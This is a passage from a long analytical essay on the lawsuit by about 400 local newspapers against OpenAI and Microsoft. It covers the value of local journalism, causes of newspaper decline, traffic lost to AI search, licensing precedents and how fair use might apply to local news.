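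A newspaper publisher would find it much harder to claim that it hadn't heard about the Times's suit, so publishers who had done nothing by 27 December 2026 would risk losing their claims over the early models. This probably explains some of the rush in the second half of the year, when the Seattle Times, Newsday, Gannett, Emmerich and Platkin's second group of publishers all sued. Stein's fair use ruling was still pending in November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). A publisher that waited for the ruling might have learned that it had a good claim only after the deadline to sue had passed.

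Claims over anything OpenAI copied after 24 June 2023 are within the time limit no matter what the publishers knew, but the local papers' evidence is weakest for those years.

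## The argument that payment is needed for local journalism to survive

Supporters of the local papers also defend the suit as serving the public, arguing that towns need reporters, that AI products are taking the income that pays them, and that payment for articles would help keep them employed. Dudley made this argument in the 10 July 2026 column that quotes Platkin, Richner and Gulban.

Two Seattle-area papers ran the column under the label "The Free Press Institute", apparently by mistake. The byline gives "The Free Press Initiative", the Seattle Times advocacy project that Dudley edits, so the column is a newspaper's advocacy rather than the finding of an independent institute. The Seattle Times also had an interest in the outcome, since it sued OpenAI and Microsoft that September. Dudley doesn't pretend to be neutral, and compares AI platforms to a pawnshop selling stolen goods.

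Dudley argues that small papers often do the only reporting in their communities, and that their decline has already left Americans less informed about civic life and more divided. AI companies now use these papers' own work to compete with them. If the publishers win or settle on good terms, the result could become a framework for paying other publishers, and a clearer rule on fair use "could turn the tide" for the roughly 5,400 papers that produce most local journalism. Dudley concedes that the industry also needs many other things.

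Even if a town badly needs its newspaper, AI may not be the main threat to the paper. And if it is, a court award may not help much.

### Whether anyone else would do the reporting

Platkin told Wildstein that local reporters, unlike AI systems, critically evaluate council meetings, investigate local crime and cover the new restaurant downtown (*Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged copyright theft*, 2026). The publishers make the same point in their complaint, adding high school football, obituaries and job listings.

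Independent research supports the newspapers. In *Who's Producing Local Journalism?* (2019), Jessica Mahone, Philip Napoli and colleagues examined more than 16,000 stories from outlets in 100 American communities. Newspapers made up about a quarter of the outlets but produced nearly 60% of the stories that were original, about the community and on a subject residents need to follow, such as schools or public safety. Television and radio stations produced far fewer of these stories.

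The same research project also found that only about 17% of stories were about the community where the outlet was based. Much of what a local outlet publishes is produced elsewhere or is about other places. Dudley's argument applies to local reporting, such as stories about the council or the school budget, but not to wire stories.

Some of the plaintiffs are also easier to replace than others. The Mountain Home News may well be the only outlet that regularly sends anyone to meetings in its part of Idaho, while several of the New York publishers work in one of the most heavily covered cities in the world. The Valley News is in between. Vermont has a large nonprofit news site, VTDigger, and both states the paper covers have public radio, though neither state's public radio could closely follow 46 towns along the Connecticut River.

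An AI system can already summarise a council meeting if the town posts a recording, and it could do this for thousands of towns at very little cost. This weakens Platkin's claim a little. But a summary wouldn't include what the council chose to leave off the agenda, and somebody has to notice, for example, that a contractor is the mayor's cousin. AI companies need reporters for that kind of information at least as much as readers do.

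### What a town loses when its paper closes

Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs claim that local news increases civic participation and reduces corruption, citing a 2022 review by the Democracy Fund, a foundation that finances journalism. The best studies broadly support this claim, though most of the effects are modest.

Newspapers tend to close in places that are already in trouble, which makes the effects of a closure hard to isolate. A town that is losing jobs may lose voters and its newspaper at the same time, without either loss causing the other. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido avoided this problem in *Do Newspapers Matter?* (2013) by studying the Cincinnati Post, which closed at the end of 2007. A contract had fixed the closing date 30 years earlier, so a sudden local downturn couldn't have caused the closure.

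"Do Newspapers Matter?" compares the Kentucky suburbs that relied most on The Cincinnati Post with suburbs that relied on it less. In the year after the Post closed, fewer people ran for municipal office in the suburbs that relied on it most, incumbents were more likely to win, and turnout fell. Turnout was still lower in 2010, although the other effects faded. The estimates are imprecise because they come from one newspaper and a small number of elections. Still, the results give some support to publishers who think small papers matter, because the Post sold only 27,000 copies when it closed and the area had another daily.

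*The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), by Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, used much more data. It tracked daily papers opening and closing across the United States between 1869 and 1928, and found that one more paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. The first paper in a market raised it by about one point, and later ones by much less. If that still holds, turnout falls most when a town loses its only paper, and little when it loses one of several. However, the study covers a period before people had television or the internet.

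The leading study of how newspaper closures affect public money is *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020) by Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy. They compared the interest local governments paid on their bonds before and after a newspaper closed with the interest in similar places that kept their papers. Borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), presumably because lenders worry more about a government that nobody is watching. A town that borrows $10 million for a school would pay up to $11,000 more a year. That wouldn't cover a reporter's salary, but a county and its towns and school districts may have many such loans.

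Ted Matherly and Brad Greenwood found in *No News Is Bad News* (2024) that federal corruption charges rose by about 7% in a court district after a major daily closed there. They interpret this as more wrongdoing, but charges are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how hard prosecutors look. The study covers major dailies, which are very different from small papers like the Rye Record.

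The evidence on polarization is the weakest support for Dudley. In *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (2018), Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway compared counties that had lost a newspaper with similar counties that hadn't. Split-ticket voting, in which people choose one party for president and another for the Senate, was about 1.9% lower where a paper had closed. The effect is real but small, and it can't explain much of the division in American politics.

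In *The Decline of Local News and Its Effects* (2018), Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless studied shrinking coverage rather than closures, which is closer to what most surviving papers face. They measured newspaper coverage of U.S. House elections in 2010 and 2014 and used surveys of the same people in both years. Where coverage shrank, people knew less about the candidates and were less likely to take part in politics. This is good evidence for Dudley's claim about civic illiteracy. It also implies that money for an extra reporter could do some good even at a paper in no danger of closing.

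The publishers' argument about trust is weaker. They cite a Pew survey in which 71% of Americans thought their local news outlets reported accurately. But the survey dates from 2019 and covered local news in general, including television, so it doesn't show that readers trust these 35 companies.

Most of the public benefit of local reporting goes to people who don't pay for it. A resident who never buys the Valley News still benefits if its reporter deters a town official from giving a contract to a friend. Economists would call this a good reason for a subsidy, but it is a less obvious reason for copyright damages, which depend on how many works a company copied, not on how much good those works did. Under the statute, a report on a high school football game could bring the same award as an investigation that took six months.

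### A decline that began long before chatbots

Three months after the column, Dudley covered the latest newspaper count in the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). The initiative, based at Northwestern University, counts the country's newspapers every year. The job figures come from the Courier-Herald, a Washington state newspaper, and the daily circulation figures come from Fortune (2025). Both were reporting on the previous year's edition of the count.

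| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Nearly 9,000 (2004) | Around 5,400 (2026) | 40% |
| Newspaper jobs | 365,460 (2005) | About 91,500 (2024) | 75% |
| Daily circulation | 50–60 million (around 2000) | Just over 15 million (2025) | 70–75% |

Northwestern counted about 6,380 newspapers in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 2,500 of the roughly 3,500 papers lost since 2004 had therefore disappeared before chatbots could have taken their readers. Classified advertising had moved to websites such as Craigslist, and much of their other advertising had moved to Google and Facebook.

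Dudley describes the past year as the point when a stream of closures became "a raging river". The number of counties with no local source of news rose by 26 to 238, the largest increase in at least five years. Closures rose less sharply. Northwestern recorded 170 in the 14 months from July 2025 to August 2026, or about 146 a year, compared with 136 in the previous report. According to 久遠 (2026), in *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合*, some of these papers merged with others, so their towns may have kept some coverage.

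Dudley attributes the closures mostly to problems with print. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% in 2026, largely because of weak print advertising and slower growth in digital income. Fuel has become more expensive, and the price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in a year, partly because American mills had closed or stopped making it. Fewer than one in five Americans pays for news. Papers are also still losing print readers. Only one of the 50 largest audited American papers increased its print circulation in the year to March 2026, according to *US newspaper circulations 2026* (Brooker, 2026).

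Zach Metzger, who directs Northwestern's count, told Poynter that many independent owners have no plan for who will take over when they die. AI companies didn't cause this problem. A 75-year-old owner whose children have moved away may close a paper that still makes a little money. A payment from OpenAI might make the paper easier to sell, but the owner would still have no one in the family to take over.

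New outlets have replaced only some of those that closed. *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), from Northwestern's Local News Initiative, identifies 287 local news start-ups between 2022 and 2026. Most of the recent start-ups publish online, so newsprint prices don't affect them, but they depend on web traffic. If AI does the most harm to web traffic, it could hurt the start-ups more than the old weeklies.

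### How much traffic newspapers have lost

Web traffic to the 100 largest American newspapers fell by more than 45% in the four years to 2025, according to What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025). AI can't account for all of the decline, because that period began more than a year before ChatGPT's release, in 2021, when the pandemic had pushed news reading unusually high.

Data from the analytics company Chartbeat show that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a fall as in the previous year (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). If the earlier fall was about 20%, publishers lost roughly half of their Google visits in two years.

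Small publishers seem to have done slightly worse. In *A 2026 study of search behavior*, Kalau (2026) reports that they lost 60% of their referral traffic in two years and argues that a two-person regional outlet has few other ways to reach readers. The figure is second-hand, and "small publishers" may include specialist blogs as well as newspapers, so it is only a rough guide to what has happened to the Valley News.

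In *Traffic is declining for local newspapers*, Culpepper (2026) compared traffic estimates for the summer of 2026 with those of a year earlier and found that almost all of the most-visited local newspaper sites had lost traffic. Visits to PennLive, the site of the Harrisburg Patriot-News in Pennsylvania, fell by about a third, from about 12.5 million in August 2025 to 8.2 million in August 2026.

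Some small papers gained readers over shorter periods. The Bozeman Daily Chronicle in Montana grew by 49% in a month after redesigning its website, and the Cape Coral Breeze, a Florida weekly, more than doubled its traffic with a contest for the best local businesses. The Cornell Daily Sun, a student newspaper, gained a million visits when it broke a story about a lawsuit. These gains each cover only one month, and PennLive itself had grown by 78% between July and August. But they show that local papers can attract readers in ways that don't depend on Google.

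Search also accounts for less of newspaper readership than the 40% figure might imply. It supplied 12% of page views for North American publishers in the third quarter of 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*). Meanwhile, direct visits and movement within publishers' own sites had grown (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*).

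These figures allow a rough estimate of a paper's losses. Suppose a paper has revenue of $2 million a year and its website gets 500,000 page views a month, 60,000 of them from search. If search traffic has fallen by 40%, the site used to get 100,000 views a month from search and has lost 40,000. At $10 of advertising per thousand views, the paper loses $4,800 a year. A 5% fall in total revenue, the average that analysts expect for the industry, would cost it $100,000.

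The real loss from search is probably larger, because some visitors would have read a second article and a few would have subscribed. If the paper also failed to gain 100 subscribers at $150 each, that would add $15,000. Even then, lost search traffic would account for less than a fifth of the $100,000. A small digital outlet with no print edition could be much worse off, because website advertising may bring in most of its revenue.

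### Google's summaries and ChatGPT

Most of the measured loss involves Google, which isn't a defendant in the Richner suit. Since May 2024, Google has put AI-written summaries above many search results for American users, and people who read a summary often don't need to click on a result.

The Pew Research Center measured this in March 2025 by tracking the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to a results page without an AI summary, but in 8% of visits to a page with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because Google tends to show them for questions, which may have led to fewer clicks anyway.

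Publishers have reported larger losses. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the worst case, and DMG had a reason to choose a striking number because it was asking the regulator to act against Google.

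The effect of ChatGPT is harder to measure because nobody can count the visits that didn't happen. When someone asks ChatGPT about a town meeting instead of searching for it, the newspaper sees only one fewer visitor from Google. ChatGPT may therefore account for some of Chartbeat's 40%. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, blame AI interfaces in general for a fall in visits to top American news sites, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. November 2024 included a presidential election, so the fall looks steeper than it would from an ordinary month.

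ChatGPT sends some readers to news sites, but far fewer than those sites have lost from search engines. Similarweb, the analytics company whose data Flynn and Fischer used, estimated in 2025 that ChatGPT had sent news publishers about 25 million visits in the first five months of that year, or about 5 million a month. Over the previous year, monthly visits from Google and other search engines had fallen from more than 2.3 billion to less than 1.7 billion, so ChatGPT was replacing less than 1% of the loss.

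That doesn't mean ChatGPT had taken the rest. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries, only 7% of people said they used a chatbot for news in a given week. Younger people did so about twice as often, and the overall share has very likely risen since. Copilot has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so its effect on the Valley News is probably smaller still.

The publishers write in the complaint that the AI boom will be "a death knell for local journalism" unless the courts hold the two companies accountable. On the evidence so far, OpenAI and Microsoft are a growing threat to papers that other forces had already weakened. Google's summaries have probably taken more readers from those papers than ChatGPT and Copilot combined. A victory over OpenAI wouldn't require Google to change its search page, though it might make Google more willing to pay.

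### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told Dudley that lawfully developed AI tools should be allowed to advance but can't replace journalists and local newspapers. Dudley credits the company with having strongly supported publishers.

Microsoft is right that Copilot is no substitute for a reporter, since it can't attend a meeting in Lebanon, New Hampshire, and ask the chair an awkward question. Platkin says much the same thing. But Copilot's answer can substitute for the reporter's article if it tells readers enough that they don't open the paper's website. Microsoft doesn't address this in its statement, and the publishers fear that AI products will replace the article and leave nobody paying for the reporter. How much such substitution matters legally is part of the fair use dispute.

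The publishers are also careful to say that they aren't against AI. Platkin told Wildstein that the suit "is not about stopping AI innovation", and Richner told Dudley the same. Gulban, a technology entrepreneur before he bought newspapers, said that AI could change the world but that the rights of people who write for a living have to be respected.

There is no reason to doubt them, since a three-person newspaper could make good use of a tool that transcribes interviews. Their position is in some tension with the request for an order removing registered works from the models, which might force OpenAI to retrain the models. The publishers may want that order mainly as a bargaining position. A company facing an expensive retraining has a strong incentive to offer a licence, which Richner and Gulban seem to want.

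### Who would get the money, and what it would buy

Dudley hopes a victory would help papers outside the suit. A judgment wouldn't pay them directly, and most would lack the copyright registrations or the time to make full use of the precedent in claims over past copying. They are more likely to benefit from future licences, if a victory persuades AI companies that paying is safer than copying.

Even then, much of the money would go to large owners. Chains own 53% of American newspapers, according to the Courier-Herald, and they can offer an AI company many more articles than an independent weekly can.

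In 2021 Australia passed a law, the News Media Bargaining Code, that pushed Google and Facebook to pay for news. The resulting deals were worth an estimated A$200 million or more a year. The public broadcaster, the ABC, used its share to hire more than 50 journalists in regional areas. Small country newspapers also got deals, partly by negotiating as a group. Commercial news companies kept their terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rest of the money went to reporting.

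The Australian money also proved unreliable. Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in March 2024 that it wouldn't renew its deals. A few months later Nine Entertainment, which owns the Sydney Morning Herald, cut about 200 jobs and gave the loss of Meta's payments as one reason. This is reasonable evidence that the payments had been supporting jobs. It also shows the risk of using money from a three-year licence to hire permanent staff.

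Canada tied payments more closely to newsrooms. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, and the organisation that distributes it divides each group's share among its outlets according to the hours their journalists work. A publisher that fires reporters therefore gets less. Meta refused to pay and blocked news on its Canadian platforms instead, and small outlets lost much of their audience as a result.

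The Richner publishers haven't asked for anything like the Canadian formula. After their lawyers took a share, a court award would go to the companies, whose owners could spend it on reporters, debts, a new press or dividends. Neither Richner nor Gulban told Dudley how his company would use the money. The failed California bill, by contrast, would have required outlets to spend most of their payments on journalists.

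American chains give some reason to doubt that payment would save local journalism. USA Today Co has several AI licensing deals, but it was still among the owners whose papers made severe layoffs in late summer 2026, according to Dudley's article for the Local News Initiative. The deals may have prevented deeper cuts. McClatchy, another of those owners, told its staff in November that local journalism is no longer a viable business model, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). An owner who believes that is unlikely to spend a windfall on local reporting.

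Neither chain is a plaintiff, and a family that has published the same weekly for decades may behave quite differently. Small papers also have fewer costs to cut. If the Rye Record, which has three employees, received enough money to pay a fourth, it would probably hire one.

Money that comes with conditions has a better record of paying for local reporting. According to an announcement linked in Dudley's column, a grant from Microsoft Philanthropies funded three new local reporting jobs at the Seattle Times. The donor and the newspaper agreed in advance what the money was for, and a damages award wouldn't come with such an agreement.

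The suit would probably bring in little compared with what local papers need. The best-supported estimate for the publishers' DMCA claim is $12.5 million, which would give each of the 400 papers a one-time payment of about $31,000 before legal fees. That might pay a reporter for six months. State and local policies were already due to provide $74 million for local news across the country in 2026, according to Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for such policies.

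Licensing could in principle provide much more. If a reporter costs $60,000 a year, one extra reporter at each of the country's 5,400 newspapers would cost $324 million a year. OpenAI could afford that, since the publishers put its revenue at $2 billion a month and the cost would be less than 2% of it. But that is more than six times what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp, and the new jobs would replace only about 2% of the newspaper jobs lost since 2005.

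## The fair use defence and how it applies to local news

If the courts hold that training on news articles is fair use, OpenAI will owe the Valley News nothing for that training. Both sides in the older news cases have asked Judge Stein to decide the issue, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. His ruling may not settle every question. According to PPC Land, the publishers in those cases sought judgment on retrieval and chatbot answers only against Microsoft, because they are still waiting for Stein to rule on their accusation that OpenAI withheld evidence.

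### What OpenAI and Microsoft argue

The defence starts from the rule that copyright does not cover facts. OpenAI relies on a 1991 Supreme Court decision about telephone directories, which held that copyright protects original expression, not hard work. By that rule, a newspaper that pays a reporter to cover a four-hour meeting gets no exclusive right to what the reporter learns there. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its main brief against the news publishers, makes the argument most fully.

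OpenAI then argues that training is "transformative", the legal term for a use that gives a work a new purpose or character. Reporters write stories for people to read, but OpenAI says it copied them to extract general patterns of language and facts about the world, so that a model could write new text. It did not intend anyone to read the copies, and it trains its models to refuse requests for old articles.

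Microsoft makes much the same case. It told Stein that a model trained on "the sweep of human language and knowledge" goes far beyond any earlier use of the articles, according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). It also said publishers can opt out of Copilot's use of their web pages and have no evidence that Copilot's answers replace their articles.

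A practical argument, made by the law professor Sag (2026) in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, is that nobody could license text at the scale of the internet. C4, a single filtered snapshot of the web, has 365 million pages, so spending even one dollar per page to find and pay the owners would cost $365 million. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* adds that only the largest AI companies could afford this, so a ruling meant to punish them would protect them from smaller competitors.

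The Trump administration sided with OpenAI in early September. The Justice Department wrote that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", as Richer (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Its filing names only the Times and OpenAI, but the department notes that the same legal arguments apply to the other parties (United States, 2026). Stein doesn't have to follow the government's view.

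The argument about facts is the hardest for newspapers to answer. The argument about public benefit is a less persuasive reason for OpenAI and Microsoft not to pay, because newspapers also benefit the public and still have to pay for newsprint.

### The "impossible" statement

Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs say in their complaint that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in testimony to the British House of Lords that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI ...". They offer this as proof that the companies infringed willfully, which would raise the maximum damages.

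The statement that OpenAI needed copyrighted work to train its models came from written evidence the company submitted in late 2023 to a Lords committee studying large language models, according to the complaint's own footnote, not from testimony by Altman. OpenAI argued that copyright now covers almost everything people write, including blog posts, forum comments and scraps of software code. It said a developer who avoided all of it would be left mostly with very old books, and a model trained on those would not meet people's needs today. In the same submission, OpenAI said it believed copyright law did not forbid training.

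In context, OpenAI admits in the statement that it trained on copyrighted text, which it hardly disputes. Willful infringement requires knowledge of breaking the law, which OpenAI doesn't admit to here, or at least reckless disregard. The statement also doesn't mention newspapers.

Arguing that OpenAI needed their work may not help the publishers. The Richner publishers call their journalism "essential" to OpenAI and Microsoft's growth. According to PayAuthors, the Times and the other plaintiffs in the older cases argue nearly the opposite, that the companies had no good reason to copy news because the companies' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalize without it. The publishers would struggle to persuade a judge of both arguments, and the second suits local papers much better, since their articles made up less than a thousandth of C4.

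### One council vote and the four factors

Suppose a town council votes 5–2 to raise water rates by 8%, and the local paper runs a report that gives the vote and the new rate, quotes two residents, and describes how the mayor lost control of the meeting. The paper's copyright covers the reporter's phrasing and, to a lesser extent, the choice and arrangement of the material. It doesn't cover the residents' words or the facts, so anyone can repeat the vote and the rate.

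OpenAI might copy this report into a training set, reproduce part of it in an answer, or fetch and summarize it when someone asks what the council did. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Justice Department wants courts to assess each use separately. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. The table gives a rough estimate of which side each factor would favor.

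| Factor | Copying for training | Reproducing a passage | Summarizing through retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours OpenAI | Favours the paper | Could go either way |
| Nature of the work | Favours OpenAI slightly | Favours OpenAI slightly | Favours OpenAI slightly |
| Amount used | Close to neutral | Depends on the length of the passage | Favours OpenAI if the answer is short |
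| Effect on the market | Unsettled, and hard for one paper to show | Favours the paper if the passage is long | Real loss of readers, but perhaps not one that copyright covers |

#### Purpose

The argument for a new purpose is strongest for training, because nobody reads the copies used for training to find out about water rates. The news publishers reply that the companies built products that deliver news to readers, which is what the articles were for. An answer that reproduces a reporter's account of a meeting about water rates serves no new purpose.

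Retrieval is harder to classify. ChatGPT first gets links and short snippets from Microsoft's Bing, then requests the text of only the pages that look relevant. OpenAI calls this a research tool that extracts facts. But a resident who asks what the council did on Monday wants the same information the paper wrote its report to provide. Rijo reported that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't, which seems about right.

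#### Nature of the work

Courts protect factual works less than imaginative ones. OpenAI gives extreme examples from older cases, including sports results from July 1941 and a list of Colorado snow totals. The council report contains more of its author's own choices than a list of snow totals, though far fewer than a novel. Courts usually give this factor little weight.

#### Amount used

Training on a 500-word news report copies all of it. Judges have accepted copying whole works when the new purpose requires it and the public sees little of the copied text. The law compares the amount copied with the whole original work, not with the size of the collection it went into, so it doesn't help OpenAI on this point that one report is a tiny part of its data.

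Copying even a short passage is more serious when the article itself is short. OpenAI says the longest verbatim passages found by experts for the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis were 29 and 43 words. Forty-three words are a tiny share of a long magazine feature but nearly 9% of a 500-word council report. The experts also used more than 250 million prompts to try to extract articles from the models. According to OpenAI, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and those copies contained on average less than 4.4% of the original text. Local articles would probably yield less, since models memorize text that many sites repeat.

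OpenAI says its retrieval software takes only relevant excerpts and limits how many words of an answer can come from one source. It also says that in over 96% of the instances the publishers complain about, it received only a snippet from Bing and never requested the article.

#### Effect on the market

A local paper is more likely to lose readers to AI summaries of its new reports than to models training on its old ones. A resident who gets the result of a water-rate vote and the new rate from a two-sentence summary the next morning may see no reason to visit the paper's website. A long passage copied into an answer could also replace the report, but this seldom happens.

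A court may not count that loss. In 2015 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Stein, ruled that Google could scan whole books and show readers short snippets. It accepted that an author might lose a sale when a snippet gave a reader the one fact they needed. But the author didn't own the fact, so copyright didn't protect that sale. OpenAI relies heavily on this ruling. A council report is especially vulnerable to the argument, because many readers want only the result of the vote.

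The paper still has a claim if the summary follows its wording and structure too closely. In 1999 the Second Circuit held that a company's abstracts of Japanese business news, many of them close to translations, infringed the originals. Judges have disagreed about AI summaries. According to OpenAI, Stein rejected the news publishers' claim about summaries in 2025 because shared facts don't make two texts substantially similar. That November Judge McMahon, in the same courthouse, let a group of publishers sue the AI company Cohere over summaries that the publishers said copied their articles' style and organisation.

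Stein has been more receptive to novelists. According to Particle News, he held that a jury could find ChatGPT's summaries of George R.R. Martin's books, and its outline for a sequel, substantially similar to the originals. A summary of Martin's plot can take his expression because he invented the plot, whereas a reporter covering a council vote didn't invent the vote.

### How judges have ruled on AI training

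By December 2026, three American trial judges had issued well-known decisions on fair use and AI training. One developer lost, one won in part, and one won because the authors suing it argued their case badly.

#### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. It used material based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The defence failed because Ross was making a rival product and because Bibas thought its copying could harm a potential market for AI training data.

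The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware and nearby states, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026, in the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. It called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

The two sides read the ruling differently. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, a copyright owners' group. Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the headnotes shouldn't have been protected. It cites the merger rule, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

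The ruling gives local papers some support for claiming copyright in factual writing. A headnote restates a judge's point in a sentence or two, so if it is protected, a 500-word council report surely is too. The comparison is weaker on competition. Jahner (2026) pointed out before the argument, in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that Ross's tool didn't generate text and competed with Westlaw more directly than chatbots compete with the works they are trained on. ChatGPT resembles a rival to the Valley News only when it answers questions about current local news.

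#### Bartz v. Anthropic

In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, calling the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". He rejected the argument that competition from AI-written books counted as harm, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more writers. The authors who sued had not alleged that Anthropic's model gave users copies of their books. Because Anthropic then settled the claims over its pirated library, no appeals court will review his reasoning on training.

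#### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later, Judge Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he disagreed with Alsup about competition. He thought training would often be unlawful because a model can produce huge numbers of works that compete with the originals even if it copies none of them, a theory lawyers call market dilution. The thirteen authors offered almost no evidence of it, which left him "no choice" but to rule for Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025). Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up the decision as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to the authors' "poor lawyering".

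Chhabria also suggested that news could be more exposed to this kind of competition than other writing, a point the Times and its co-plaintiffs quote. But Sag notes that Chhabria's remarks on dilution weren't necessary to his decision, and the Justice Department rejects the theory altogether. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times argues both California rulings are irrelevant because the authors in those cases never showed that AI answers competed with their books. The authors could not appeal the fair use ruling immediately because other issues in the case were still going to trial.

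#### Other decisions of 2026

In April the Third Circuit held that the website UpCodes was probably making fair use of building standards that governments had adopted as law, even though it republished them word for word. According to Sterne Kessler, the court reached that result because the standards' owner had not proved that the site had taken its market. That reasoning could hurt newspapers that have no figures for lost readers.

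In a case about the internet provider Cox, the Supreme Court also made it harder to hold a company responsible for what its users do. Because of that decision, Stein dismissed on 6 August the theory that Microsoft and OpenAI were liable for materially contributing to infringement by users (Microsoft (2026) quotes the order in its motion in the authors' cases). The Richner publishers lose little, since they accuse the companies of infringing directly or of profiting from infringement that they could have stopped.

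A court in San Francisco was due to hear another fair use motion on 30 October, in a case about the Mosaic language models, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

#### What Stein has to follow

None of these AI rulings binds Stein, who has to follow only the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. The Google Books decision is the companies' best precedent in New York, but two other Second Circuit rulings favour the publishers. In 1994 the court ruled against Texaco for photocopying journal articles for its scientists, partly because the company could have paid for a licence. In 2018 it ruled against TVEyes, a service that let clients search recordings of television news and watch clips. The court thought the search function somewhat transformative, but TVEyes was supplying content that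 Fox News could have licensed.

Training is fairly close to Google Books, because OpenAI makes internal copies and shows the public little of them. Retrieval looks more like TVEyes, at least when an answer includes much of the reporter's own text. Stein could well accept the defence for training, therefore, and leave some claims about answers for a jury.

### What is different for a small paper

#### Proving lost readers

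OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied how individuals' visits to news sites changed after they started using ChatGPT. He found no effect on the Times, the Daily News group or Ziff Davis. He had too little data to do this for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked only at their overall traffic. The Valley News would be even harder to study, because it may be impossible to find a few hundred of its readers in a national sample of web users and then tell which of them had stopped visiting because of ChatGPT.

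The crucial issue may be who has to prove harm or its absence. Fair use is a defence, so the news publishers argue that the companies must show there was no harm. The Second Circuit has taken that view in the past. If Stein agrees, missing data is a problem for OpenAI as well as for the small paper. He should also consider what would happen if every developer copied in the same way, because the Supreme Court has told judges to ask about "unrestricted and widespread conduct". That helps a publisher whose own articles made no visible difference to any model.

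OpenAI also answers the training claims by arguing that nobody's demand for today's news depends on the Times's old articles. Over 95% of the Times articles in the case came out before OpenAI was founded in late 2015. The local papers' articles in C4 are likely to be more recent on average, but ChatGPT came out more than three years after the C4 snapshot, so a report on a 2019 council vote, for example, was also old by then.

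#### Imitation local news

The dilution theory fits local news well. The publishers in the older cases calculate that OpenAI's paid service could generate a million 500-word articles for about $6,800, PPC Land reports. At that price, ten stories a day about one town would cost about $25 a year. The publishers also point to Prism News, which they say has a staff of four and runs 200 AI-written publications posing as local newsrooms and hobby sites.

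Sites like these could take advertising from a real paper and confuse its readers, but connecting that harm to copying is harder. A model that had never seen the Valley News could still write a plausible story about a school board, and the small share of local text in the training data suggests it would do so about as well as a model that had. A court that accepted the dilution argument would probably have to consider the effect of training on news in general.

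#### The market for licences

Every deal in which an AI company pays for news makes it easier to argue that OpenAI could have paid. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training, reasoning that a copyright owner is entitled to them only if training requires a licence, which is what the court has to decide. Bibas counted them, and the Texaco decision gives Stein some reason to do so. Sag replies in his brief that these deals don't establish a broader market for training rights, because companies often sign them to get access to text or avoid a lawsuit.

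The argument that OpenAI's copying deprived publishers of licence fees is weaker for small papers, since nearly all of OpenAI's deals are with large publishers. A judge could believe that OpenAI might have bought a licence from the Times in 2019 and still doubt that it would have found and paid the Rye Record. Collective licensing schemes have since made such payments more realistic, but they help more with current articles than with copying from seven years ago.

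#### Paywalls

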